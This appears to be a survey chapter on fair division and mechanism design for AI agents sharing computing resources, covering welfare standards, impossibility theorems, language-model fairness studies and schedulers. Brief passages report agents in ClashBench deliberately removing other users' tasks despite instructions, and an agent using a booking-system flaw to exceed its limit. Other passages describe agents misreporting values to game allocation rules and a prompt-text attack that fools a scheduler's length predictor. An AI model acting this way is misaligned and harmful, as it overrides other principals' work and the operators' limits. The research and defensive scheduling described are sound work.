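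*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) studied language-model agents that bargained with each other as drivers. The exchanges escalated in every negotiation that broke down, but in only 2.7% of those that ended in agreement. Constructive give-and-take appeared in 49.5% of the successful negotiations and 19.7% of the failed ones. After one agent applied pressure, the other tended to lower its demand in negotiations that succeeded and raise it in those that failed, so some pairs recovered from a hostile exchange. The researchers caution that these patterns do not establish what caused the breakdowns. Agents might have escalated because their demands were incompatible from the start.

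Liang and Xu's agents could make offers, accept them or leave, but they could not take the goods. In *ClashBench*, where agents were technically able to remove another task, they deliberately interfered in more than half of the runs. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason not to take a high rate of agreement as evidence that agents would still negotiate if they could use force. A better test would give two agents a scarce resource to divide, let either seize it at a known loss to itself, and vary the size of that loss. Fearon's theory predicts that well-informed agents able to make binding deals would settle whenever the loss was above zero, and that the stronger agent would get more as its own loss from seizing the resource shrank.

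## What makes an allocation good, and why no rule has every virtue

Agents that avoid a fight still have to choose among the many divisions they would all accept, and so does an operator that allocates a resource on their behalf. Pareto efficiency narrows the choice very little, since giving one agent everything is often efficient. Economists and philosophers have proposed stronger standards, but these can lead to very different divisions even in simple cases.

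### Three standards of welfare

Under the *utilitarian* standard, the best allocation is the one with the highest sum of utilities. Under the *egalitarian* standard, it is the one whose worst-off agent has the highest utility. Under the *Nash product* standard, it is the one with the highest product of utilities, as in Nash's bargaining solution when every agent would get nothing without a deal.

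Suppose agents A and B are sharing a machine's last twenty hours, and each can use any number of them. A produces three units of work an hour and B produces one. If A gets *x* hours, A produces 3*x* units and B produces 20 − *x*. The total, 20 + 2*x*, is highest when A gets all twenty hours. The lower of the two outputs is highest when they are equal, at *x* = 5. The product of the two outputs, 3*x*(20 − *x*), is highest at *x* = 10.

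| Standard | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's output | B's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Egalitarian | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Nash product | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

All three allocations are Pareto efficient, but the egalitarian one produces half as much as the utilitarian one. The Nash product gives a compromise by balancing percentage changes in output. At ten hours each, moving a few minutes from B to A raises A's output by the same percentage as it lowers B's.

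*Justice After Identity* (2026) recounts a dispute about which standard an impartial person would choose. The economist John Harsanyi showed that someone who had an equal chance of being anyone and wanted the highest expected utility would choose the utilitarian standard. In the example, a person equally likely to be A or B expects 30 units under that standard, 20 under the Nash product and 15 under the egalitarian one. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would allow only inequalities that benefited the least advantaged, and would not accept a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. But Rawls was discussing a society's basic institutions, and it is less clear that his argument extends to one evening's use of a machine.

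The egalitarian standard and the Nash product also need refining when jobs are all-or-nothing. If three agents each have a ten-hour job and only twenty hours are available, at least one agent always gets nothing. The lowest utility and the product are then zero whether two jobs finish or none do, so both standards rank these outcomes equally. One solution is to apply the standards to the agents' expected utilities under a lottery. Drawing lots to decide which two jobs finish is then a good choice by all three standards.

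Extra capacity can make an agent worse off under some of these standards. Suppose a server has 12 units of memory and 12 of processor capacity. Each of one agent's tasks needs one unit of memory and two of processor capacity, and each of another agent's tasks needs the reverse. Under all three standards, each agent runs four tasks. If the operator doubles the processor capacity, the first agent runs twelve tasks and the second none under the utilitarian standard, while they run six and three under the Nash product. Under the egalitarian standard, each still runs four. The second agent's principal would therefore have a reason to oppose the upgrade under either of the first two standards.

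### Fairness criteria

Welfare standards rank allocations, whereas fairness criteria set a test that each allocation passes or fails. Let *v*ᵢ(*S*) be the value that agent *i* places on a set of items *S*. Suppose there are *n* agents, *M* is the set of all the items, and agent *i* receives the bundle *A*ᵢ. The four main criteria are:

- *Proportionality*: every agent gets at least 1/*n* of the total value by its own measure, so *v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*M*)/*n*.
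- *Envy-freeness*: no agent prefers another's bundle to its own, so *v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ) for every *i* and *j*.
- *Envy-freeness up to one item* (EF1): any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the other agent's bundle.
- *Maximin share*: every agent gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself by dividing the items into *n* bundles and taking the worst one.

If a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values and every item is handed out, an envy-free allocation is also proportional, because a bundle at least as good as all the others is at least as good as the average. In the twenty-hour example, ten hours each is both envy-free and proportional. The egalitarian division is neither, since A gets only five of the twenty hours and would prefer B's fifteen.

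These first two criteria can be impossible to meet when there is only one indivisible item. If two agents want the last place in a booking system, the one who misses out gets nothing, which is less than half the value, and would prefer what the other got. Leaving the place empty would remove the envy but waste the place. A coin toss gives both agents an equal chance of getting the place, but one still ends up without it.

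The two weaker criteria are easy to meet here, but they don't help the loser. Removing the single item from the winner's bundle leaves nothing to envy, so EF1 holds. An agent dividing one item into two bundles would have to leave one empty, so its maximin share is zero.

EF1 and the maximin share are more useful when there are several items. Suppose two agents both value four time slots at 8, 5, 4 and 3. Half the total is 10, but no combination of slots adds up to 10, so one agent must get less than a proportional share. The most even division is 8 + 3 against 5 + 4, which makes the maximin share 9. Giving one agent 8 + 5 and the other 4 + 3 still satisfies EF1, because removing the best slot from the larger bundle leaves only 5, but the second agent gets 7, less than its maximin share.

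When values add up in this way, an EF1 allocation always exists, and maximising the Nash product finds one that is also Pareto efficient (provided every agent can get something of value). A maximin-share allocation may not exist with three or more agents. Uriel Feige and colleagues found a case with nine items in which each of three agents has a maximin share of 40, but every allocation gives at least one agent 39 or less.

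### Comparing utilities, and whose utilities to count

The utilitarian and egalitarian standards require a common scale for different agents' utilities. The twenty-hour example used units of work. If B's principal values each of B's units four times as highly as A's principal values each of A's, the utilitarian standard gives all the hours to B instead of A, and the egalitarian standard gives A about 11.4 hours instead of five. Maximizing the Nash product still gives each agent ten hours, because multiplying one agent's utility by a constant multiplies the product for every allocation by the same constant, so the same allocation has the highest product. Proportionality and envy-freeness don't require a common scale either, since each agent compares bundles using only its own values.

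Some systems create a common scale by giving everyone the same total to distribute. On Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, each person's values for all the items add up to 1,000. If A and B did the same, each would value an hour at 50. Under the egalitarian standard, they would then get ten hours each, while under the utilitarian standard, all divisions that use every hour would be equally good. This treats the agents equally only in a formal sense, because a principal who barely needs the machine counts as much as one whose business depends on it.

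Allocating resources among AI agents also raises the question of whose welfare the numbers represent. An agent's stated needs come from its principal, who can change them by rewriting the instructions. A principal can also run more agents. If an operator divides twenty hours equally between two agents, and the principal of one replaces it with three copies, that principal's share rises from ten hours to fifteen. Dividing the hours equally among principals would prevent this, but the operator would need to know which agents belong to whom.

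### Private information and strategy-proofness

Each of these standards requires information that often only the agents or their principals have. An operator can measure how much memory a job uses, but not how much its result is worth. If the operator has to ask the agents, they may do better by misreporting. Under the egalitarian standard, A could claim to produce only one unit an hour and get ten hours instead of five. Under the utilitarian standard, B could claim to produce four units an hour and get the whole machine.

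Agents can also manipulate the Nash product by misreporting what they value. Suppose agents A and B share two machines, each available for twenty hours. A can use either equally well, but B can use only the first. If both report honestly, B gets all of the first machine and A gets all of the second. If A claims that the second machine is almost useless to it, the rule gives A nearly half of the first machine to compensate. A also keeps the second machine, because B has no use for it, and ends up with about thirty useful hours instead of twenty.

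A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no agent ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. If *f* is the mechanism, *t*ᵢ is agent *i*'s true information, *r*ᵢ is any other report it could make and *r*₋ᵢ stands for the others' reports, this means

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*t*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*f*(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ)).

Agents facing a strategy-proof mechanism don't need to predict each other, and a principal gains nothing by using a more cunning agent. Strategy-proofness is easy to achieve alone but hard to combine with other virtues. For example, a rule that ignores all reports and splits everything equally is strategy-proof, but it wastes hours on agents that can't use them.

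### Four impossibility theorems

The oldest of these results, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, concerns a group choosing a single outcome. Suppose a rule uses the agents' rankings, and no chance, to choose the outcome, at least three outcomes can occur, and agents may rank the outcomes in any order. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks one particular agent's favourite. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives this from a more general theorem that also covers procedures in which agents do something other than submit rankings. Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975, and *Barriers to manipulation in voting*, a handbook chapter, gives a modern statement.

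With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof, because an agent can't gain by voting for the one it likes less. With three, an agent may do better by abandoning a favourite that can't win. Suppose five agents vote on when to restart a shared server, and the day with the most votes wins, with ties going to the earlier day. Two want Monday, two want Tuesday, and the fifth prefers Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. If the fifth agent votes honestly for Wednesday, Monday wins, so it does better by voting for Tuesday. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, when three or more outcomes are possible, no other voting rule removes all such opportunities without making one agent a dictator.

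The theorem does not always apply to allocation problems, because agents often care only about their own share, which rules out some rankings of outcomes. But a second theorem applies when each agent is to receive one object. *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems* (Zhou, 1990) considers mechanisms that assign objects by lottery, using reports of how strongly each agent wants each one. It shows that with at least three agents and no payments, no such mechanism is always strategy-proof, Pareto efficient in expected utility, and fair in the limited sense that agents with identical preferences do equally well.

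To see the conflict, suppose three agents must share three time slots, one each. All of them value the best slot at 1 and the worst at 0. Two value the middle slot at 0.2, and the third values it at 0.9. If they choose in a random order, each has a one-third chance of each slot, so the first two expect 0.4 each and the third about 0.63. All three would do better if the third always took the middle slot and the others tossed a coin for the remaining two. The third would then get 0.9, and the others would expect 0.5 each.

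An efficient mechanism therefore has to respond to how strongly agents want things, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose instead that all three value the middle slot at 0.6. If the mechanism treats them equally, each expects a value of about 0.53. If it gives the middle slot to whoever reports the highest value for it, an agent that claims 0.7 is sure to get that slot, which is worth 0.6 to it. Zhou's theorem implies that no efficient mechanism that treats agents equally can avoid this problem in every case.

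*Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) describes related results for mechanisms that use only rankings. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved that efficiency, a strong form of strategy-proofness and equal treatment are incompatible for these mechanisms too. Akshay-Kumar Katta and Jay Sethuraman proved a similar result for agents that may be indifferent between objects, with envy-freeness in place of equal treatment.

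Payments make it possible to measure how strongly agents want things, but a strategy-proof mechanism that always chooses the outcome with the highest total value cannot also guarantee that payments add up to zero. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed this in the late 1970s for agents whose utility is the value of the outcome to them plus any money they receive, with no restriction on those values.

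An agent reports honestly only if it pays for the loss it causes to others. Suppose A values a slot at $10 and B values it at $6. If A gets the slot and pays the $6 that B reported, however much more A reported, neither agent gains by lying. But if B receives that payment, B can collect $9 by reporting $9. The money therefore has to leave the group, at least in some cases, which makes the agents poorer as a group even though the slot goes to the agent that values it most.

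The fourth theorem weakens the requirement of honesty and is still negative. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows its own value for the object but not the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a certain range, and the ranges overlap. Both agents are risk-neutral. Under these conditions, no mechanism can meet all four of these requirements:

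1. Honesty is each agent's best policy on average, if the other is honest.
2. Neither agent expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
3. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
4. No outsider subsidises the trade.

The result also covers free-form haggling between agents. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, one could build a mechanism that takes the values both sides report, works out what each would have done, and produces the same outcome. If either agent could gain by lying about its value, the original bargaining would not have been in equilibrium. Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

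A seller gains by overstating what an item is worth to it, and a buyer gains by understating it. One way to remove both incentives is to pay the seller the buyer's full value and charge the buyer only the seller's. An outsider has to cover the difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, this subsidy averages about $16.67, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

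Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism in this example allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A simple procedure achieves this by having both sides name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52 and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so they miss a trade worth $20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get about 84% of the possible gains.

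The overlapping, continuous ranges are essential. Suppose the seller's value is either $1 or $4, and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, with equal probability. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile trade and gives neither side a reason to lie. If each side's value also has even a small chance of falling anywhere between its two extremes, the fixed price misses some worthwhile trades.

### Ways around the theorems

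Each theorem rules out only a particular combination, so a designer can decide which requirement to relax.

| Theorem | Way out | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Consider only cases where agents care about their own share | The freedom to rank outcomes in any order |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Choose the dictator at random | A choice that doesn't depend on chance |
| Zhou | Let agents pick in a random order | Efficiency |
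| Zhou | Let agents pick in a fixed order | Equal treatment |
| Zhou | Give agents equal budgets of artificial money | Strategy-proofness |
| Green–Laffont | Send the payments outside the group | Payments that add up to zero |
| Green–Laffont | Make honesty best only on average | Strategy-proofness |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite | Pay a subsidy | Independence from outsiders |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite | Require both sides to take part | Voluntary participation |
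| Myerson–Satterthwaite | Accept some missed trades | Efficiency |

In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia question another of Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumptions, that an extra dollar is always worth the same to an agent. Efficient trade can be possible if agents dislike risk enough, or if their wealth strongly affects what they are willing to pay. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also notes that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A busy market for computing time could therefore waste much less than two agents negotiating over one booking.

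The theorems apply only to information the operator can't check, and to agents that misreport whenever doing so benefits them. Agents that were honest even when lying would benefit them could avoid the problem, but a principal could often gain by instructing its agent to lie.

### How language models divide goods for others

A language model that allocates resources has to follow some standard, even if nobody specifies one. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods "fairly" in thousands of randomly generated cases, typically with five recipients and fifteen goods. The models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total utility. But they averaged only 17% to 36% on EF1, where 100% means the allocation fully satisfies it. An ordinary algorithm that maximised the Nash product scored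 100% on EF1 and still achieved 86% of the highest possible total utility.

These apparently utilitarian results may partly reflect what is easy to compute. Giving each item to whoever values it most maximises the total and requires no planning, and the researchers had told the models to answer without written reasoning. When the prompt listed everyone's values for each item together, which makes this method easier, Claude and Gemini moved further towards the highest total.

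*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) provides stronger evidence that ability matters. Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten problems that people had answered in an earlier study. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only division that gave everyone the same utility. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Yet when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a short list, they usually chose the equal-utility division. For these two models, much of the difference from people seems to come from trouble finding that division rather than trouble recognising it as fair. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 rarely chose it even from a list.

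Matching people's choices isn't always an improvement. In nine of the ten problems, no Pareto-efficient allocation gave everyone equal utility. In another of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, there are three items and two people. One division gives each person a utility of 35 but throws one item away, while another gives them 45 and 65. The egalitarian standard favours the second, because the worse-off person gets 45 instead of 35.

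In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models over longer periods. Each model assigned a series of tasks to 12 smaller models of differing ability, and each task counted as a benefit to the model that received it. The researchers scored each allocator by multiplying equality (how evenly it spread the tasks) by efficiency (successful answers relative to their cost). They conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency.

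The baselines suggest that the models allocated tasks poorly. A rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks so far, and broke ties in favour of the more efficient one, scored 36.5, higher than any of the 20 models. Assigning tasks at random scored 27.6, higher than all but five. A rule that favoured the most efficient recipients achieved an efficiency of 122, while no model exceeded 70. The models thus produced a lot of inequality without the output that a utilitarian would want in return. One cause was that several of them, including GPT-5, relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual results. The models could also see only the last three rounds.

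Prompts can change the standard, but only partly. Threatening the allocators with penalties for inequality, or promising rewards for equality, raised the equality score by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but usually reduced efficiency. Cookson and colleagues found that asking explicitly for EF1 helped. GPT-4o and Gemini followed the criterion more consistently when the prompt presented it as a pure mathematics problem and didn't mention fairness or goods.

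### How language models judge their own share

An agent acting for a principal has to decide whether to accept an offer more often than it has to decide how to divide goods among others. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put models in this position and compared them with 150 people who had answered the same questions. In each question, four pirates had divided ten items, and the model or person had to say whether they found their own share acceptable or wanted to swap with somebody.

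People and models ranked the criteria in a similar order, but most models were stricter about the weaker ones. When models could see every bundle, they usually accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did. People accepted allocations that met only a weaker criterion, such as EF1 or the maximin share, about half the time. Most models accepted these much less often, and those with advanced reasoning almost never did. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4.

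Every model took more than 80% of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while people took less than half. Most models never made a swap that left them worse off to help someone else, but a substantial fraction of people did. Models usually compared a share with a proportional or envy-free one when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked about swapping. The study counts refusing a swap as a judgement that the allocation is fair, but an agent can take a better bundle without thinking its original one was unfair.

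This strictness could harm an agent's principal. When no envy-free allocation exists, an agent that insists on one may reject a deal its principal would have accepted, leaving everyone worse off. If many agents share the same model, they may all reject the same compromises. The experiment didn't test this directly, since the models lost nothing by calling a share unacceptable.

The results on envy are mixed. The three models that Cookson and colleagues tested favoured high totals even when this left recipients envious, but the same models often chose envy-free divisions in the smaller problems that Hosseini and Khanna used. The newer models that Han and colleagues tested objected to envy when their own share was at stake, which could be because they had a stake or because the models themselves differ. Either way, a principal can't assume that an agent told to be "fair" will apply the standard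 the principal intends. Cookson and colleagues suggest using a language model to interpret what people want and a conventional algorithm to calculate the division, so that the standard is explicit and people can check the result.

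## Allocating without payment

Many operators ration a resource without charging for it. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) gives the example of teams inside one internet company that compete for the same computers. Other operators avoid prices because they don't want the richest principal to win every time. Without prices, operators have to ration by something else, such as arrival time, chance or stated need, and agents can try to manipulate each of these.

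### Queues, locks, quotas and lotteries

Under *first come, first served*, the operator serves the oldest waiting request whenever capacity comes free. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running language models on shared GPUs, schedule requests this way (Lee, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, 2026). The operator doesn't need to know what any job is worth, but one long job at the front can hold up many short ones. The rule also favors fast agents over those with greater need. An agent can claim a place before it knows whether it will want one, or retry so often that one of its requests is bound to arrive just as a place opens. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) classes a system as unfair if the lack of an explicit policy lets differences in timing, retry rate or network delay persistently skew the agents' shares.

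Serving the shortest job first prevents long jobs from blocking short ones, but the operator has to know how long each job will take. Some model-serving systems predict the length of a response from the prompt, which the user controls. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) showed that adding certain text to a request can make one such predictor greatly underestimate the length of the response. In tests that mixed five altered requests with 20 ordinary ones, the altered requests finished up to 1.53 times faster on average. The researchers prepared the text with full access to the model and the predictor, which users of a commercial service normally lack. Sorting the predictions into a few broad groups reduced the advantage.

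A lock with a time limit, or *lease*, gives an agent sole use of a resource for a few minutes and lapses unless the agent renews it. If the agent crashes, the others wait a few minutes instead of forever. Leases also end a deadlock, provided agents can't keep renewing them while they wait for another resource. An agent can abuse this system by renewing a lease on a resource it isn't using. A cap on renewals stops this but may also cut off a job that needs longer. An agent may also fail to notice that its lease has lapsed and keep writing to a file that now belongs to another agent. The usual remedy is to number the leases in order and have the storage system reject any write with a lower number than the highest it has received.

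A fixed quota gives each agent a set amount per period regardless of what it requests, so agents gain nothing by exaggerating. But capacity sits idle when one agent needs less than its quota and another needs more. Trying to prevent this waste can give users a reason to fake use. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough, for instance 80% of the time. Users responded by running empty loops. A cloud provider set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, and users who found the quota for one stage too low disguised that work as the other.

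A lottery gives every claimant the same chance, so an agent can't gain by arriving early or claiming to be in a hurry. But it might still enter for something it barely needs, because entry is free. In *serial choice*, agents take turns in a fixed or random order, and each picks what it likes best from what is left. An agent can't influence its place in the order, so it does best to choose honestly. Serial choice works best when each agent takes one item. If the resource is divisible and nobody limits the picks, the first agent can take all of it.

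A, B and C each have a ten-hour job and share twenty hours of machine time. A queue, a lottery or serial choice lets two of them finish, but equal quotas let none finish because each gets less than seven hours.

### Proportional shares and max-min fairness

Suppose three agents need 4, 8 and 14 units of a resource with a capacity of 20, and each can use any amount up to its need. An operator might divide the resource in proportion to requests. If each agent requests what it needs, the requests total 26, so each gets 20/26 of its request and the third gets about 10.8. But if the third agent asks for 28 instead, the requests total 40, every agent gets half of its request, and the third gets the full 14 it needs. The other two then have a reason to exaggerate as well, and with no limit on requests, the figures soon carry no information about need.

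*Max-min fairness* makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The operator divides the capacity equally and redistributes whatever an agent doesn't want. An equal share here is 6⅔ units, but the first agent wants only 4, which leaves 16 for the others, or 8 each. The second agent needs exactly 8, and the third gets the remaining 8.

| Rule and requests | Agent needing 4 | Agent needing 8 | Agent needing 14 |
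|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, all honest | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Proportional, third asks for 28 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Max-min, all honest | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Max-min, third asks for 28 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Max-min fairness is strategy-proof, and it guarantees each of *n* agents either everything it asks for or at least 1/*n* of the resource. Ghodsi and colleagues call it the only "reasonable" rule with both properties, and list operating systems, networks and data centres that use it. An operator can also weight the agents, so that an agent with weight 2 gets twice the share of an agent with weight 1 when neither gets everything it asks for.

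An agent gains nothing by exaggerating its needs under this rule, but it may not lose anything either. If the first agent asked for 10 units, all three would get 6⅔. The first would leave 2⅔ unused, and the other two would lose 1⅓ each. An agent that isn't sure how much it will need therefore has good reason to ask for extra. An operator can limit the damage by measuring what agents use and reclaiming what they leave unused.

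Max-min fairness is also suitable only for work that benefits from a partial share. As with equal quotas, A, B and C would all fail to finish their jobs.

### Several resources at once

Most computing jobs need both processors and memory, so it is less obvious what an equal share is. An operator could add up each user's percentage of every resource and equalise the totals. Ghodsi and colleagues show how this can fail in a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. One user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 GB, and another's each need 1 processor and 2 GB. With equal totals, the first user gets 30 processors and 30 GB, enough to run 15 tasks. Half of the cluster would be enough for 17.5 tasks, so this user would be better off with a separate half than sharing the whole.

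*Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011) proposes an alternative based on each user's *dominant resource*, the resource for which its tasks need the largest fraction of the total supply. The operator applies max-min fairness to users' shares of their dominant resources.

Suppose there are nine processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is processors. The operator always starts the next task for whichever user has the smaller dominant share:

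1. The first user starts a task and has 2/9 of the memory.
2. The second user starts a task and has 1/3 of the processors.
3. The first user, now behind, starts another and has 4/9.
4. The second user starts another and has 2/3.
5. The first user starts a third and also has 2/3.

All nine processors are now busy, with three tasks running for the first user and two for the second. Four GB of memory remain unused. If the users had split the machine in half, they could have run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks.

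Dominant resource fairness is Pareto efficient, envy-free and strategy-proof, and every agent does at least as well as it would with an equal share of each resource (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, 2015). Maximising the Nash product would use all of the processors and memory in the example, with about 4.1 tasks for the first user and 1.6 for the second. But the second user could then raise its total to 1.8 by falsely claiming that each of its tasks needs 2 GB. The same lie would not change the allocation under dominant resource fairness.

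These properties depend on agents needing resources in fixed proportions and being able to use a fraction of a task. Parkes and colleagues show that when only whole tasks count, no strategy-proof rule can be Pareto efficient and also guarantee either envy-freeness up to one task or the benefit from sharing. They propose a rule that gives up strategy-proofness but keeps the other three properties. It assigns one whole task at a time, choosing the task that keeps the largest share held by any agent as small as possible.

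Under dominant resource fairness, total utility can also fall to about 1/*m* of the maximum, where *m* is the number of resources. Parkes and colleagues prove that the same is true of any rule that is strategy-proof, envy-free or guaranteed to benefit everyone who shares.

### Discarding part of the resource

Agents that can substitute one resource for another don't fit this model. In the earlier example, two machines were each available for twenty hours, and A could use either while B could use only the first. A gained about ten hours under the Nash product by pretending that the second machine was almost useless to it.

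The *partial allocation mechanism*, which Cole and colleagues designed, removes this incentive without using money:

1. Using the agents' reports, find the allocation with the highest Nash product.
2. For each agent, find the allocation that would have the highest product for the others if that agent were absent.
3. Divide the others' product when the agent is present by their product when it is absent. The agent keeps this fraction of its share, and the operator discards the rest.

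If A reports honestly, B gets twenty hours whether A is there or not, so A keeps all twenty of its own. B's presence cuts A from forty hours to twenty, so B keeps only half of its share, or ten hours. If A lies, the calculation assigns it about ten hours on the first machine and all twenty on the second. That leaves B with ten hours instead of the twenty it would have without A, so A keeps only half of its thirty or so hours. A ends up with about fifteen hours, five fewer than if it had reported honestly.

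The general proof is short. Let *x* be the allocation from step 1 and *x*₋ᵢ the one without agent *i*. The agent's final value is

*v*ᵢ(*x*) × Πⱼ *v*ⱼ(*x*) / Πⱼ *v*ⱼ(*x*₋ᵢ),

where both products run over the other agents and use the values they reported. The agent can't affect the denominator. The numerator is the product of everyone's values, and step 1 already makes it as large as possible if the agent tells the truth.

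Cole and colleagues prove that their mechanism gives each agent at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the value it would get under the Nash product allocation. They also show that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee every agent more than half of that value in groups of all sizes, or more than three-quarters when there are only two agents.

The loss is greatest when all the agents want the same single resource. If five identical agents share one machine, each keeps only 41% of its one-fifth share, and 59% of the machine's time goes unused. An equal split would also be strategy-proof and would waste nothing, so the mechanism is worth considering only when agents value several resources differently. It also assumes that an agent's value grows smoothly with its share, which excludes all-or-nothing jobs. The operator cannot give the unused time back to the same agents, because they might then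 gain by lying.

### Agents that arrive over time

An operator usually has to allocate capacity without knowing who will ask for it later. One rule gives each new slot to the claimant that has received the fewest so far, with a coin toss for ties. But agents can game this rule by not claiming slots they want. Suppose three slots are allocated one at a time. A wants all of them, B wants the first and third, and C wants only the second. If A claims every slot, it gets 1.125 on average. If it lets B have the first, it gets 1.25 on average, because it then has priority over B for the third slot unless it wins the second. A separate coin toss for every slot would remove the incentive to hold back, but it could leave one agent with a long run of losses.

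Schedulers for language models continuously decide whose request to serve next, because an agent sends a new request after almost every step. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scheduler, VTC, that tracks how much service each client has received and serves the client with the least first. This limits what a client can gain by flooding the queue, a misbehaviour that *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) simulates in its tests.

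Yang and colleagues point out that equal shares at every moment can slow agents down for no benefit. If two ten-hour jobs share a machine equally, both finish after twenty hours. If they run one after the other, the first finishes after ten hours and the second still finishes after twenty. Justitia therefore works out the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing, then serves them in that order, giving each as much capacity as it can use. It cut average completion time by 57.5% compared with VTC. About 8% of agents finished later than under VTC, by less than 10% on average. But to find the order, Justitia has to predict how much work each agent will need. A principal that could make its agent's job look small might get it served early, as in the attack that Dai and colleagues tested on a different scheduler.

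Lee and colleagues' scheduler, Duru, avoids such predictions. It compares the time an agent has spent waiting and running with an estimate of how long the work done so far would have taken on an otherwise idle system. It adjusts for the number of agents sharing the system and gives priority to those furthest behind their fair share. Duru admits an agent that has fallen too far behind even when the system has reached its normal memory limit. An agent shares one allowance with any helpers it starts, so it can't get a larger share by starting more of them.

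Some of the delays that Duru corrects arise when a server keeps an agent's processed text in memory while the agent uses a tool, to avoid processing the text again. In tests on records of real coding agents, a policy of this kind achieved up to 1.5 times the throughput of first come, first served. But as more agents ran at once, waiting agents could find no room in memory. Scarcity made some waiting unavoidable, but the policy concentrated it on a few agents, and the 99th-percentile slowdown, measured against an equal share of capacity, rose from 2.7 to 22.9.

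Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced this 99th-percentile slowdown by an average of 44.4%. Its throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of an existing system's. In one combination the slowdown got worse because long prompts delayed the requests running beside them, which changing the order in which requests are served can't fully prevent.

Light users may gain the most from fair scheduling. *SAGA* (2026) tested its scheduler, which does rely on predictions, with ten clients, some of which sent far more work than others. It reports that 99.2% of tasks finished within 1.5 times their expected duration, compared with 67.3% under vLLM. For the lightest users, the figures were 98.7% and 43.2%.

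### Who enforces the rule

An allocation rule has little effect if agents can take more than it gives them. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest form of enforcement. In *ClashBench*, an instruction to spare existing work prevented only a small share of takeovers. A lock is somewhat stronger, but an agent with enough privileges can delete it.

Instructions work only through the agent's decisions, which vary with the model, the wording and the surrounding software. Permissions limit what the agent can do regardless of what it decides. An agent without the right to stop other users' programs can't stop them, even if it misreads its task or thinks a running program has been abandoned. *ClashBench* therefore recommends giving agents the fewest privileges they need, isolating their tasks and enforcing quotas. It also recommends snapshots to recover lost work and tools that take account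 of who owns a task.

When agents are isolated, memory reserved for one may sit idle while another runs out, and agents that can't see each other can't arrange a swap. Unless they have some way to request resources and hand them over, they will fail and retry during a shortage. Permissions also work only if the software enforces them correctly. The gym's booking system limited early bookings, but a flaw let the agent get around the limit.

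Somebody also has to run the scheduler and set the permissions. This is usually straightforward inside one company. When agents belong to different organisations, an operator with its own agents may favour them, so the other organisations need a way to check how it allocates capacity.

### One principal with many agents

Even a well-enforced rule can fail if it counts agents instead of principals, because a principal can gain by running copies. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* notes that if *N* agents get equal shares, a principal that runs *m* of them gets *m*/*N* of the total.

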